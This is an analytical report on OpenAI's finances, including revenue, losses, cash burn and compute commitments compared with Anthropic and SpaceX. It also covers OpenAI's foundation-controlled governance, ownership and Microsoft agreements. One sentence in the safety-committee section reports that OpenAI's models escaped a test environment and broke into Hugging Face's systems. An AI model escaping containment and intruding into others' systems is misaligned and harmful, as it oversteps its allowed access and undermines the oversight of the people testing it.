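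Different accounting rules affect net losses in particular. Zhipu and MiniMax report under international standards, and SpaceX and Anthropic under US ones. MiniMax treated its preferred shares as debt and recorded a loss when their value rose. SpaceX had $38.8 billion of preferred stock at the end of 2025, but listed it separately from its debts and shareholders' equity, and recorded no such loss. International standards also divide nearly all rent on long leases into depreciation and interest, and leave the interest out of the operating result, while US standards keep the whole rent on many leases in operating costs.

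Deciding which compute counts as research is the hardest problem, because each company divides the cost of shared chips in its own way. At SpaceX, a chip that trained Grok in April would normally add to research costs. If Anthropic rented the same chip in June, the chip's depreciation would become a cost of revenue. SpaceX could therefore report lower research spending while owning just as many chips, and its cost of serving customers could rise even if use of Grok did not increase.

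Ratios of one part of a company's costs to another are less sensitive to these differences, because they do not depend on size or currency. Compute made up about 72% of Zhipu's research and development costs in the first half of 2025, and at least 61% of the SpaceX segment's over the full year. For Anthropic the share was about two thirds in the first half of 2026, if its research bill was $9.7 billion. All three spent well over half of their research budgets on compute, although they differ greatly in size and in how they get their chips.

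## OpenAI's finances before it publishes a prospectus

OpenAI loses far more money than any company that publishes its accounts, but it has not published its own. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash over the year. Journalists got these figures from unnamed sources and from documents written for investors.

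### How good the evidence is

OpenAI's executives share figures that are hard to check. In August, chief financial officer Sarah Friar showed staff slides on which run-rate revenue had grown 35% since the start of the quarter and its enterprise portion had grown 50%, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI首席财务官告知员工：公司最迟将于2027年上市* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Growth rates are of little use without the starting amounts, and executives choose which rates to show.

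Figures that OpenAI gives investors deserve more weight, because US law forbids fraud in private share sales as well as public ones. Friar and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented the third-quarter results to investors on a call on 10 November. The Information and Bloomberg then reported the results from people familiar with them, while The Wall Street Journal saw documents, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. No auditor's opinion came with the figures, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

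Such figures can look better confirmed than they are. CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) and 东方财富网's *离盈利越来越远？* (2026) both give operating losses of $9.3 billion for the first quarter and $12.3 billion for the second, but they don't confirm each other independently because both relay foreign press reports of what OpenAI told investors that August.

Court exhibits are usually genuine, and witnesses can be questioned about them under oath, but lawyers choose them to win an argument about something other than the company's finances. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is largely about its founding and its change from a charity into a business. In reply to the suit, OpenAI published a 2018 email in which Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The email helps explain why OpenAI sought outside money, but it doesn't show what the company spends now.

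OpenAI's listed shareholders and suppliers publish accounts that investors can sue over, but those accounts cover OpenAI only indirectly. A shareholder reports its share of OpenAI's loss or a change in the value of its stake, and a supplier usually combines OpenAI's orders with those of other customers.

### Revenue by quarter

*OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) gives revenue for the first two quarters of 2026 from a Wall Street Journal report. The figure for late 2025 is calculated from the first quarter's revenue and growth rate, which the Chinese analysis *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) puts at 35.7%.

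| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue times four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $4.2 billion (by calculation) | | $16.8 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $5.7 billion | 36% | $22.8 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | 18% | $26.8 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $10.0 billion | Almost 50% | $40.0 billion |

The second quarter disappointed investors. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time, and Wheatley wrote that ChatGPT's growth had stalled. OpenAI told investors that growth had picked up since it launched new models in July, but gave no numbers. Revenue did jump in the third quarter, to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to demand for newer models and enterprise products, and Bloomberg also credits aggressive price cuts. 张 reports that OpenAI cut the price of one version of its GPT-5.6 model by 20%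 and another by 80%.

Revenue is also shifting toward enterprise customers. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports Brockman's statement that the enterprise business doubled in the third quarter and now brings in more than half of revenue. If he meant run-rate revenue, enterprise customers supplied at least $25 billion of the $50 billion in September, up from about $12.5 billion, or a little over 40%, at the end of June. The June share fits 张's estimate that consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of revenue early in the year.

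OpenAI's advertising business is still small. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February, and by August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

### How $26.8 billion and $40 billion can both be right

In mid-August, newspapers reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue had passed $40 billion. A few days later they reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, equivalent to only $26.8 billion a year. Readers who saw both figures could reasonably have suspected that one was wrong.

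Later figures make it possible to trace the gap. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the run-rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, and that Friar said it had grown 70% since the end of June. That puts the run-rate at about $29.4 billion at the end of June. Friar's slides of 19 August showed growth of 35% from the end of June.

| Measure | Annual rate |
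|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue times four | $26.8 billion |
| Run-rate at the end of June ($50 billion divided by 1.7) | $29.4 billion |
| Run-rate on 19 August (35% higher) | $39.7 billion |
| Run-rate reported for mid-August | Over $40 billion |
| Run-rate at the end of September | About $50 billion |

Revenue growth explains nearly all of the gap. About $2.6 billion comes from growth during the second quarter, since revenue was higher in June than in April, and about $10.3 billion comes from growth in July and August.

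Third-quarter revenue is another check. If the run-rate rose steadily from $29.4 billion to $50 billion, it averaged $39.7 billion, which would produce $9.9 billion of revenue in three months. OpenAI reported $10 billion to investors. The close match makes it unlikely that journalists misheard a number or that someone made one up. It does not test how OpenAI defines revenue, because every number in the calculation came from OpenAI.

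But a person with knowledge of the $40 billion figure told The Information that it included revenue OpenAI received when Microsoft sold its models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, so the figure was too high. Friar's growth rates imply that the overstatement was small, unless they also included the Azure revenue.

### The $70 billion figure

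On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion. Nobody attributed the difference of roughly $20 billion to lost business, and the press gave two main explanations for it.

One explanation for the $70 billion figure is that somebody had restated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, says that investors wanted a like-for-like figure, so the $70 billion included partner sales that OpenAI leaves out of its own total. Those sales would have to add $20 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion, an increase of 40%, whereas switching methods changes Anthropic's revenue by an estimated 6% to 10%. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*,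 a Reuters report, calculates that Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. A 40% increase for OpenAI is possible only if partners keep most of what customers pay them for its models, or if the figure includes sales from which OpenAI no longer earns anything.

The other explanation is that one investor heard Friar say that the run-rate had grown 70% and made an estimate from that. The arithmetic fits well, because $40 billion plus 70% is $68 billion. The investor would have applied the growth to August's figure instead of June's, counting the growth of July and early August twice. No report describes the investor's method, so this is a guess.

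The sources also disagree about whether the figure came from OpenAI. A person who spoke to CNN said it did not, while Reuters reported that OpenAI had signalled the figure to investors at a separate event. Professional investors in talks about a $1 trillion company were unsure of its sales to within $20 billion.

OpenAI then told investors that it expected its run-rate to reach $70 billion by the end of December, according to Bloomberg. Its latest revenue forecast casts doubt on this. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue for 2026. It had earned $22.4 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter. A company with a run-rate of $50 billion would earn $12.5 billion in a quarter without growing. If OpenAI's run-rate were climbing steadily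 from $50 billion to $70 billion over the quarter, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $15 billion and the year's total more than $37 billion.

The $35 billion figure may be rounded, a cautious estimate or out of date. If it is accurate, OpenAI's growth nearly stopped in the autumn, shortly after its best quarter. Audited revenue for 2026 will show whether that happened.

### Operating losses

The size of OpenAI's loss depends on whether stock-based pay is included. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) explains that the adjusted losses are calculated from the margins in the investor documents. In the third quarter, a margin of minus 109% on revenue of $10 billion meant a loss of $10.9 billion. 金融界 reports that this figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Adding it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the same figure the Financial Times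 reported three weeks later.

| Quarter of 2026 | Adjusted operating loss | Pay in shares | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | | | $9.3 billion | $1.63 |
| Second | $10.1 billion | $2.2 billion (by subtraction) | $12.3 billion | $1.84 |
| Third | $10.9 billion | $2.6 billion | $13.5 billion | $1.35 |

OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell in the third quarter, but its total loss grew because revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.5 billion. The loss per dollar should keep falling if most of the extra spending went on training models that OpenAI will sell next year. But if most of it went on serving customers at lower prices, OpenAI would have to raise prices or make its models much cheaper to run.

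OpenAI's total operating costs were about $23.5 billion in the third quarter, compared with $17.5 billion at Anthropic, which had 70% more revenue. The Financial Times calculated that OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was larger than Anthropic's over its whole history. The two companies count partner sales differently, but this doesn't affect the size of their losses.

OpenAI's net loss could be much larger or smaller than its operating loss. Anthropic's net loss was far larger than its operating loss in the first half of 2026 because it had to record a charge when its valuation rose. OpenAI has also raised money at rising valuations, but outsiders don't know how much of that money came on terms that would require a similar charge.

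### Cash use

The newest report on OpenAI's cash, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), says that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026. It puts the year's cash burn roughly 80% above forecast, which implies that OpenAI had expected to burn about $25 billion. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it forecasts that revenue will triple to about $105 billion.

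The $45 billion is plausible given the reported losses. If share-based pay was $2 billion in the first quarter and the fourth quarter matches the third, the adjusted operating loss for the year would be about $39 billion. That would leave about $6 billion for equipment, deposits to suppliers and other payments not yet recorded as costs.

OpenAI's longer forecast, from a July 2026 presentation, is for negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. The Financial Times first reported the story, and Dey (2026) wrote in *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

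If the five-year total still holds, OpenAI will use $85 billion in the first two years and $193 billion in the next three, or about $64 billion a year. But if the July forecast assumed $25 billion for 2026, the extra $20 billion would bring the total closer to $300 billion, unless OpenAI spends less later. 张 reports that OpenAI does not expect to break even before 2029 or 2030, so by its own projections it will use the most cash in the years just before it hopes to stop losing money.

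The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would cover 2026 and 2027 if all of it arrived in cash, which supports Friar's claim that the company can choose when to list. But it would leave little for 2028, and OpenAI is already looking for more. Dina reports that OpenAI has given investors extra time to join a $20 billion round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That $20 billion would last six months at the rate OpenAI expects to spend in 2027. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

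### Research, customers and free users

张's analysis of the first quarter is the most detailed breakdown of OpenAI's costs, though it does not give sources for all its figures. It puts gross profit at $2.2 billion, or 39% of revenue, and research and development costs at $8.6 billion.

| First quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion |
| Direct cost of providing the service | −$3.5 billion |
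| Research and development | −$8.6 billion |
| Sales, administration and other costs (by subtraction) | −$2.9 billion |
| Operating loss | −$9.3 billion |

Based on these figures, OpenAI would have had an operating loss of about $0.7 billion if it had done no research. Research accounts for nearly all of the gap between its revenue and costs, though OpenAI, like Anthropic, could not have stopped doing research for long.

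The breakdown does not show how much of the research spending went to compute. At Anthropic, compute made up about two thirds of research costs in the first half of the year. If OpenAI's share was similar, it spent about $5.7 billion on research compute in the first quarter. It also spent some part of the other $3.5 billion on serving users. OpenAI would have earned between 60 cents and one dollar for each dollar it spent on compute, compared with $1.40 for Anthropic in the same quarter.

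ChatGPT's free users are part of the reason. CBINEWS notes that OpenAI subsidises hundreds of millions of them. Anthropic, which relies mainly on usage fees, has less of this cost.

OpenAI's gross margin depends heavily on where it records the cost of free users. Suppose a company has $10 billion of revenue and spends $6 billion on running its models, including $2 billion on free users. Its gross margin is 40% if it counts all $6 billion as a direct cost, but 60% if it counts the $2 billion as marketing, on the ground that free users may subscribe later. The operating loss is the same either way. The reported fall in OpenAI's margin, from 42% in 2025 to 39%, could mean that paying customers had become less profitable or only that more people were using the free version.

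### The changing plan for compute

OpenAI has revised its planned spending on compute several times in a year, and the published totals differ in what they measure.

| When | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Commitments over eight years, according to a post by Sam Altman, the chief executive |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target given to investors, to 2030 |
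| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Forecast to 2030, first reported by The Wall Street Journal |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Investor presentation, probably for 2026 to 2030 |
| August 2026 | About $665 billion | Purchases to 2030 that 张 calls non-cancellable |

Part of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion reflects a shorter period rather than a retreat. The later increases are easier to interpret. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes the July revision as an attempt to gain an edge in the intense competition for compute, and mentions worries that the investments are too large.

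Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports the highest of the recent totals, $856 billion. It dates from the same month as the $750 billion total, so the $106 billion difference probably reflects different definitions. One total might cover only cloud services, while the other might add chips that OpenAI buys itself. Stan also notes that the same presentation forecast lower cash use than an earlier one, so OpenAI expected customer payments to more than cover the increase in compute spending.

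The presentation gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI needs to sell. If it spends $856 billion on compute over five years and uses up $278 billion of cash, revenue has to cover the remaining $578 billion, plus salaries and all other costs. OpenAI expects revenue of only $140 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined. Even if all of that went to compute, revenue from 2028 to 2030 would have to cover another $438 billion of compute, an average of $146 billion a year, on top of other costs.

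The more of OpenAI's planned spending is binding, the more trouble a shortfall would cause. If $665 billion is non-cancellable, OpenAI could cut only $85 billion from the $750 billion version of the plan, or $191 billion from the $856 billion version. But the $665 billion is the weakest figure in the table. It exceeds the $600 billion that OpenAI was planning to spend in total as recently as February, so either OpenAI signed a lot of contracts in a few months or the two figures cover different things. Anthropic's filing is also a reason for caution, since it showed that almost a quarter of what the company called its commitments came from agreements that were conditional or that a party could end.

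### What suppliers' accounts add

Publicly traded suppliers must report how much customers have contracted to buy. 鲍 and 张 list several of these figures, along with OpenAI's announced deals, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*.

| Supplier | OpenAI's reported commitment | What the supplier's own accounts or announcements show |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion (press reports, 2025) | Contracted future sales of $638 billion to all customers |
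| Microsoft | $250 billion, no timetable given | Contracted future sales of $625 billion at the end of 2025, about 45% of them to OpenAI |
| Amazon | $138 billion over eight years | |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion by September 2025 | Contracted future sales of about $104 billion to all customers in June 2026 |

The four commitments total about $710 billion, excluding chips that OpenAI orders directly and a data-centre campus it is leasing from a SoftBank company. The total also includes years after 2030, so it can't confirm the $665 billion, but it shows that a number of that size is plausible.

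Microsoft's figure is the best evidence in the table, because Microsoft reported OpenAI's share in its own results. That share, 45 per cent of $625 billion, is about $281 billion, which is $31 billion more than the announced deal. The difference may come from earlier contracts.

OpenAI accounts for at most 47% of Oracle's backlog, which would be its share if none of the $300 billion had yet turned into sales. Oracle's total doesn't show how much it has already delivered, so OpenAI's exact share is unknown. About $75 billion of the backlog involves customers who pay in advance or supply their own chips, so Oracle needs to raise less money to serve them.

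The accounts are more useful for judging whether suppliers can deliver. Oracle used $23.7 billion more cash than it brought in and spent $55.7 billion on equipment and buildings. 鲍 and 张 give both figures as quarterly, but the figures probably cover the full year, because Oracle plans to spend about $70 billion in the following year. CoreWeave used $5.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Both companies depend on lenders and new shareholders to finish building, as do some of Anthropic's suppliers.

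Limited supplies of chips and electricity could also keep OpenAI's actual spending below its forecasts, even if it wants every chip it has ordered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first custom chip, plans to install 1.3 gigawatts of these chips in its 2027 financial year, but warned that the timing would depend on land, power and buildings.

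Wheatley points out that the suppliers' deals in turn depend on OpenAI's ability to pay, and that their share prices could fall steeply if OpenAI misses its targets. A supplier must warn investors if it doubts that a major customer can pay, so a change in the wording of Oracle's filings might be an early sign of trouble at OpenAI.

### Estimating OpenAI's loss from Microsoft's accounts

A company that owns enough of another to influence it, but not enough to control it, normally accounts for its stake using the equity method. It adds its share of the other company's profit or loss to its own results. If a company owns 25% of a start-up and records a $3 billion loss from that stake, the start-up lost about $12 billion.

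Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Before a reorganisation in late October, it held 32.5% of OpenAI, not counting the effect of recent funding rounds. Afterwards it held about 27%. The reduction was smaller than Microsoft's share of OpenAI's loss because losses reduce a company's tax bill. The table assumes a tax rate of 21%, the US federal rate.

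| Assumption about tax | OpenAI's loss with a 32.5% stake | OpenAI's loss with a 27% stake |
|---|---|---|
| No tax saving | $9.5 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 21% tax saving | $12.1 billion | $14.5 billion |

The figures that include a tax saving are better, and the 32.5% stake is closer to what Microsoft held during the quarter. Together they put OpenAI's loss at about $12 billion, or somewhat more if the funding rounds had already reduced Microsoft's share. The estimate also assumes that Microsoft made no other adjustments and bore losses in proportion to its stake. Its share of the losses may not have been proportional, because OpenAI's investors had unusual rights to its profits at the time.

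The estimated $12.3 billion loss for the second quarter of 2026 is a net loss, which can include changes in the value of investors' claims. 张 writes that it was nearly 60% of the loss for all of 2025, which would make the 2025 loss about $21 billion. OpenAI is unlikely to have run up more than half of a full year's operating loss in one quarter while its revenue was growing steadily. A revaluation like Anthropic's is a more likely reason for the high estimate.

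The method did not work at all in the next quarter, when Microsoft recorded a gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI, mainly because of the reorganisation. Dividing that gain by Microsoft's 27% stake would suggest that OpenAI had made a profit of $28 billion.

SoftBank's accounts are even less useful for this purpose. It carries its OpenAI stake at fair value, so it reports a gain when new investors pay a higher price, regardless of how much OpenAI is losing. In the quarter to September 2025, SoftBank made a net profit of about 2.5 trillion yen, largely from OpenAI, while Microsoft recorded a multibillion-dollar loss from its own OpenAI stake.

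### What a prospectus would settle

A prospectus with audited accounts should answer most of the questions that these sources leave open:

- **How does OpenAI define revenue?** It would have to explain which partner sales it counts in full, which it counts in part, and what changed when the Azure payments stopped. If it gives a run-rate, it would have to publish the formula.
- **How much of its compute goes to research?** The accounts must give total research and development costs. The form has no line for the compute within them, but Anthropic published enough to work out its own split, and investors will expect the same from OpenAI.
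- **Which compute commitments are firm?** The notes and management's discussion would separate contracts that OpenAI must pay from those it can end, with the years in which payments fall due. This would replace the totals of $600 billion to $1.4 trillion with one that investors can sue over.
- **What do free users cost?** OpenAI would have to say where it records the cost of serving them if that materially affects its margin. It might not give the amount.
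- **How large is the net loss, and why?** The accounts would separate the cost of running the business from changes in the value of investors' claims.
- **How much cash does OpenAI have?** The balance sheet would also show its debts, and the notes should describe any promised funding that depends on conditions.

Other questions could stay open after the listing:

- **Will revenue reach $105 billion in 2027?** OpenAI has told private investors that it expects this, but companies usually leave forecasts out of a prospectus.
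- **What did it cost to train a particular model?** No item on the form asks for this.
- **Does a $20 ChatGPT subscription make money?** OpenAI can report its consumer business as a whole, or combine it with everything else if its managers run the company as a single unit.
- **What does OpenAI pay for each chip or hour of computing?** It may redact prices from the contracts it files if they are not material.
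- **Can its suppliers deliver on time?** OpenAI would have to describe the risk, but the answer depends on the finances and building sites of other companies.

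## OpenAI's ownership, its controlling foundation and its ties to Microsoft

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the foundation kept a special class of shares that lets it choose the company's directors. A prospectus would have to describe this structure. Much of it is already public, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, published the terms on which they allowed the restructuring.

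### How the foundation chooses directors

The special shares are called Class N, though Anthropic uses that name for shares with almost no votes. As long as the foundation holds them, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records what OpenAI promised the state. The foundation could sell all its ordinary shares to pay for grants and still appoint the company's directors.

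The foundation can also remove directors, but others may have that power too. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the restructuring, described the foundation's right in November 2025 as "non-exclusive". The memorandum treats Class B stock as having some vote in director elections, so Class B holders may also be able to remove directors. A prospectus would show who holds those shares and how large a majority they would need to do so.

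Nine of the 11 members of the foundation's board also sit on the company's board, so the directors who supervise the company for the foundation are mostly supervising themselves. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. OpenAI had promised to add a second nonprofit-only director within a year and appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, as the watchdog site *OpenAI Report Card* notes. Unlike most of the foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company board they help elect.

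### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After reviewing the plan for more than a year, Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" to a version that kept the oversight. California had signed a memorandum with largely the same terms a day earlier.

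Under the memorandum, the company needs the foundation's written approval to:

- change its governance guidelines
- change its mission
- sell itself or its main assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create most other kinds of share that can vote for directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its power over the board. The memorandum does not let the attorney general veto these changes, but the notice leaves time to go to court. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

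Some of the promises require more than a stock exchange would. Most of the company's directors must be independent, and so must every member of its audit, pay and nominating committees. OpenAI could probably claim the exemption for controlled companies that Anthropic uses, but its promise to California would still bind it. The company's own board decides who counts as independent, which weakens the requirement.

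### The safety committee

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance those interests with the company's mission. Suppose a two-month delay to a new model would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales. Its directors must ignore that loss if the delay is a safety matter, but they can count it if they treat the release date as a business decision. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published how it distinguishes safety matters from business decisions.

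The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Kolter, its chair, can attend all the company's board meetings. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and that its questions had delayed other models. His sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

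In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's power to stop releases could not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models, but outsiders do not know whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff to help the committee's part-time members supervise the company. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

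### Who owns the shares

When the restructuring closed, the foundation held about 26% of OpenAI, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's first tax filing since then valued its shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* probably describes the same rights, which give the foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

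The $122 billion funding round of March 2026 reduced existing shareholders' percentage stakes. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The Information reports that SoftBank was to pay in three parts by October.

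OpenAI therefore has a reason to go public besides the money the IPO would raise. Without Amazon's $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion, barely more than the $85 billion in cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026 and 2027.

In April an unofficial table of OpenAI's shareholders circulated online. It was labelled "estimated/reconstructed", according to The VC Corner. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* gives the unofficial table's main figures. The table below compares those figures with a calculation that starts from the October stakes and assumes that OpenAI issued shares only for the March round. The ranges show the results with and without Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

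| Holder | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round (calculated) | Unofficial table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26% | 22% to 23% | 25.8% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% to 24% | 26.8% |
| SoftBank | Among the others | At least 3.5%, plus its diluted earlier stake | 11.7% |
| Amazon | | 1.8% to 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Nvidia | | At least 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Staff and other investors | 47%, including SoftBank | 42% to 44%, including SoftBank's earlier stake | 27.6% (by subtraction) |

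The unofficial figures for the two largest holders are probably too high. Microsoft could not have kept almost the same percentage when OpenAI sold new shares worth a seventh of the company, unless Microsoft bought some of them. OpenAI's announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone*, put the foundation's stake at "over $180 billion", or about 21% of the new $852 billion valuation. A 25.8% stake would have been worth $220 billion.

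How much of the company employees own is also unclear. Greg Brockman has the largest known individual holding, about 3.5% of the company. He disclosed at the Musk trial that it was worth $30 billion (*OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The unofficial table lists the stake of Sam Altman, the chief executive, as "None/Pending". A prospectus would show both men's holdings and whether Altman is due to receive any shares.

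### The Microsoft agreements

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest known supplier as well as a large shareholder. By the end of 2025 it had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) digest of Microsoft's quarterly filing. The two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025 and again on 27 April 2026.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
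|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive, to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, uncapped | 20% until 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| Cloud services | OpenAI can buy from any cloud company and commits another $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure | Microsoft stays the main cloud partner, but OpenAI can sell its models through any cloud |

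In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon's cloud the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, which conflicted with the October terms. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the deal but did not sue. The April amendment removed the conflict by ending Microsoft's exclusive rights.

The amendment also ended the link between OpenAI's payments and AGI, a term for AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. Quartz (2026) quotes the companies' statement that the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Fortune (2025) reported that the October terms let Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. It is unclear from published accounts of the April terms whether Microsoft still has this right, so an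 investor would need to see the contract.

*Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, and that OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. The $24.1 billion is nearly twice the total Microsoft has committed to invest in OpenAI, so OpenAI must be paying mostly with money from customers and other investors.

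*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI's own revenue from all its customers was also about $10 billion that quarter. If Microsoft's 20% revenue share applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, it accounted for about $2 billion of Microsoft's $10 billion, and most of the other $8 billion was probably for cloud services.

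### What a revenue share does to a $100 sale

Suppose a customer pays OpenAI $100. OpenAI spends $40 on Azure to serve that customer and owes Microsoft $20 as its share of the revenue. OpenAI could record the $20 as a cost or, if accounting rules allowed, deduct it from revenue. Either way, the profit is $40 before research and other costs.

| | Share recorded as a cost | Share deducted from revenue | After OpenAI reaches the cap |
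|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 | $100 |
| Microsoft's share | −$20 | Already deducted | None |
| Cost of serving the customer | −$40 | −$40 | −$40 |
| Profit | $40 | $40 | $60 |
| Margin | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Microsoft records $60 of revenue from the same sale, so the two companies could together report $160 although the customer paid only $100. Each company counts its own sales correctly, but anyone who adds up AI revenue across the industry will count some of the money twice.

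The last column matters for OpenAI's later results because its margin would jump when its revenue-share payments to Microsoft reached the cap, even if its models were no cheaper to run. Particle News' *OpenAI-Microsoft deal caps revenue share at $38 billion, shifts to non-exclusive licensing* puts the cap at $38 billion, which is 20% of $190 billion in revenue, but it is an aggregator's summary and so a weak source. OpenAI forecasts $140 billion of revenue for 2026 and 2027 combined. If that is right and the cap counts payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI would reach it during 2028. A prospectus should confirm the size of the cap and when payments start counting towards it.

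### Executives' outside interests

Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to a court exhibit described in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The SEC's rule on insider transactions usually goes back three financial years, and the deals below are the most likely to fall under it.

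| Person | Outside interest | Dealing with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | About $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion power start-up | Talks on buying power, and a proposed investment |
| Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo | Shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the restructuring |
| Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI company | Sierra is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" |
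| The directors David Vélez and Robin Vince | Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer | Purchases of OpenAI's services |

The Helion proposal best shows why investors would want the details. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about press reports that the deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. At that price, before any dilution, Altman's $1.7 billion stake would have been worth about $11 billion. According to the same reports, some OpenAI employees stayed out of an internal discussion of the deal because they feared their messages could end up in court.

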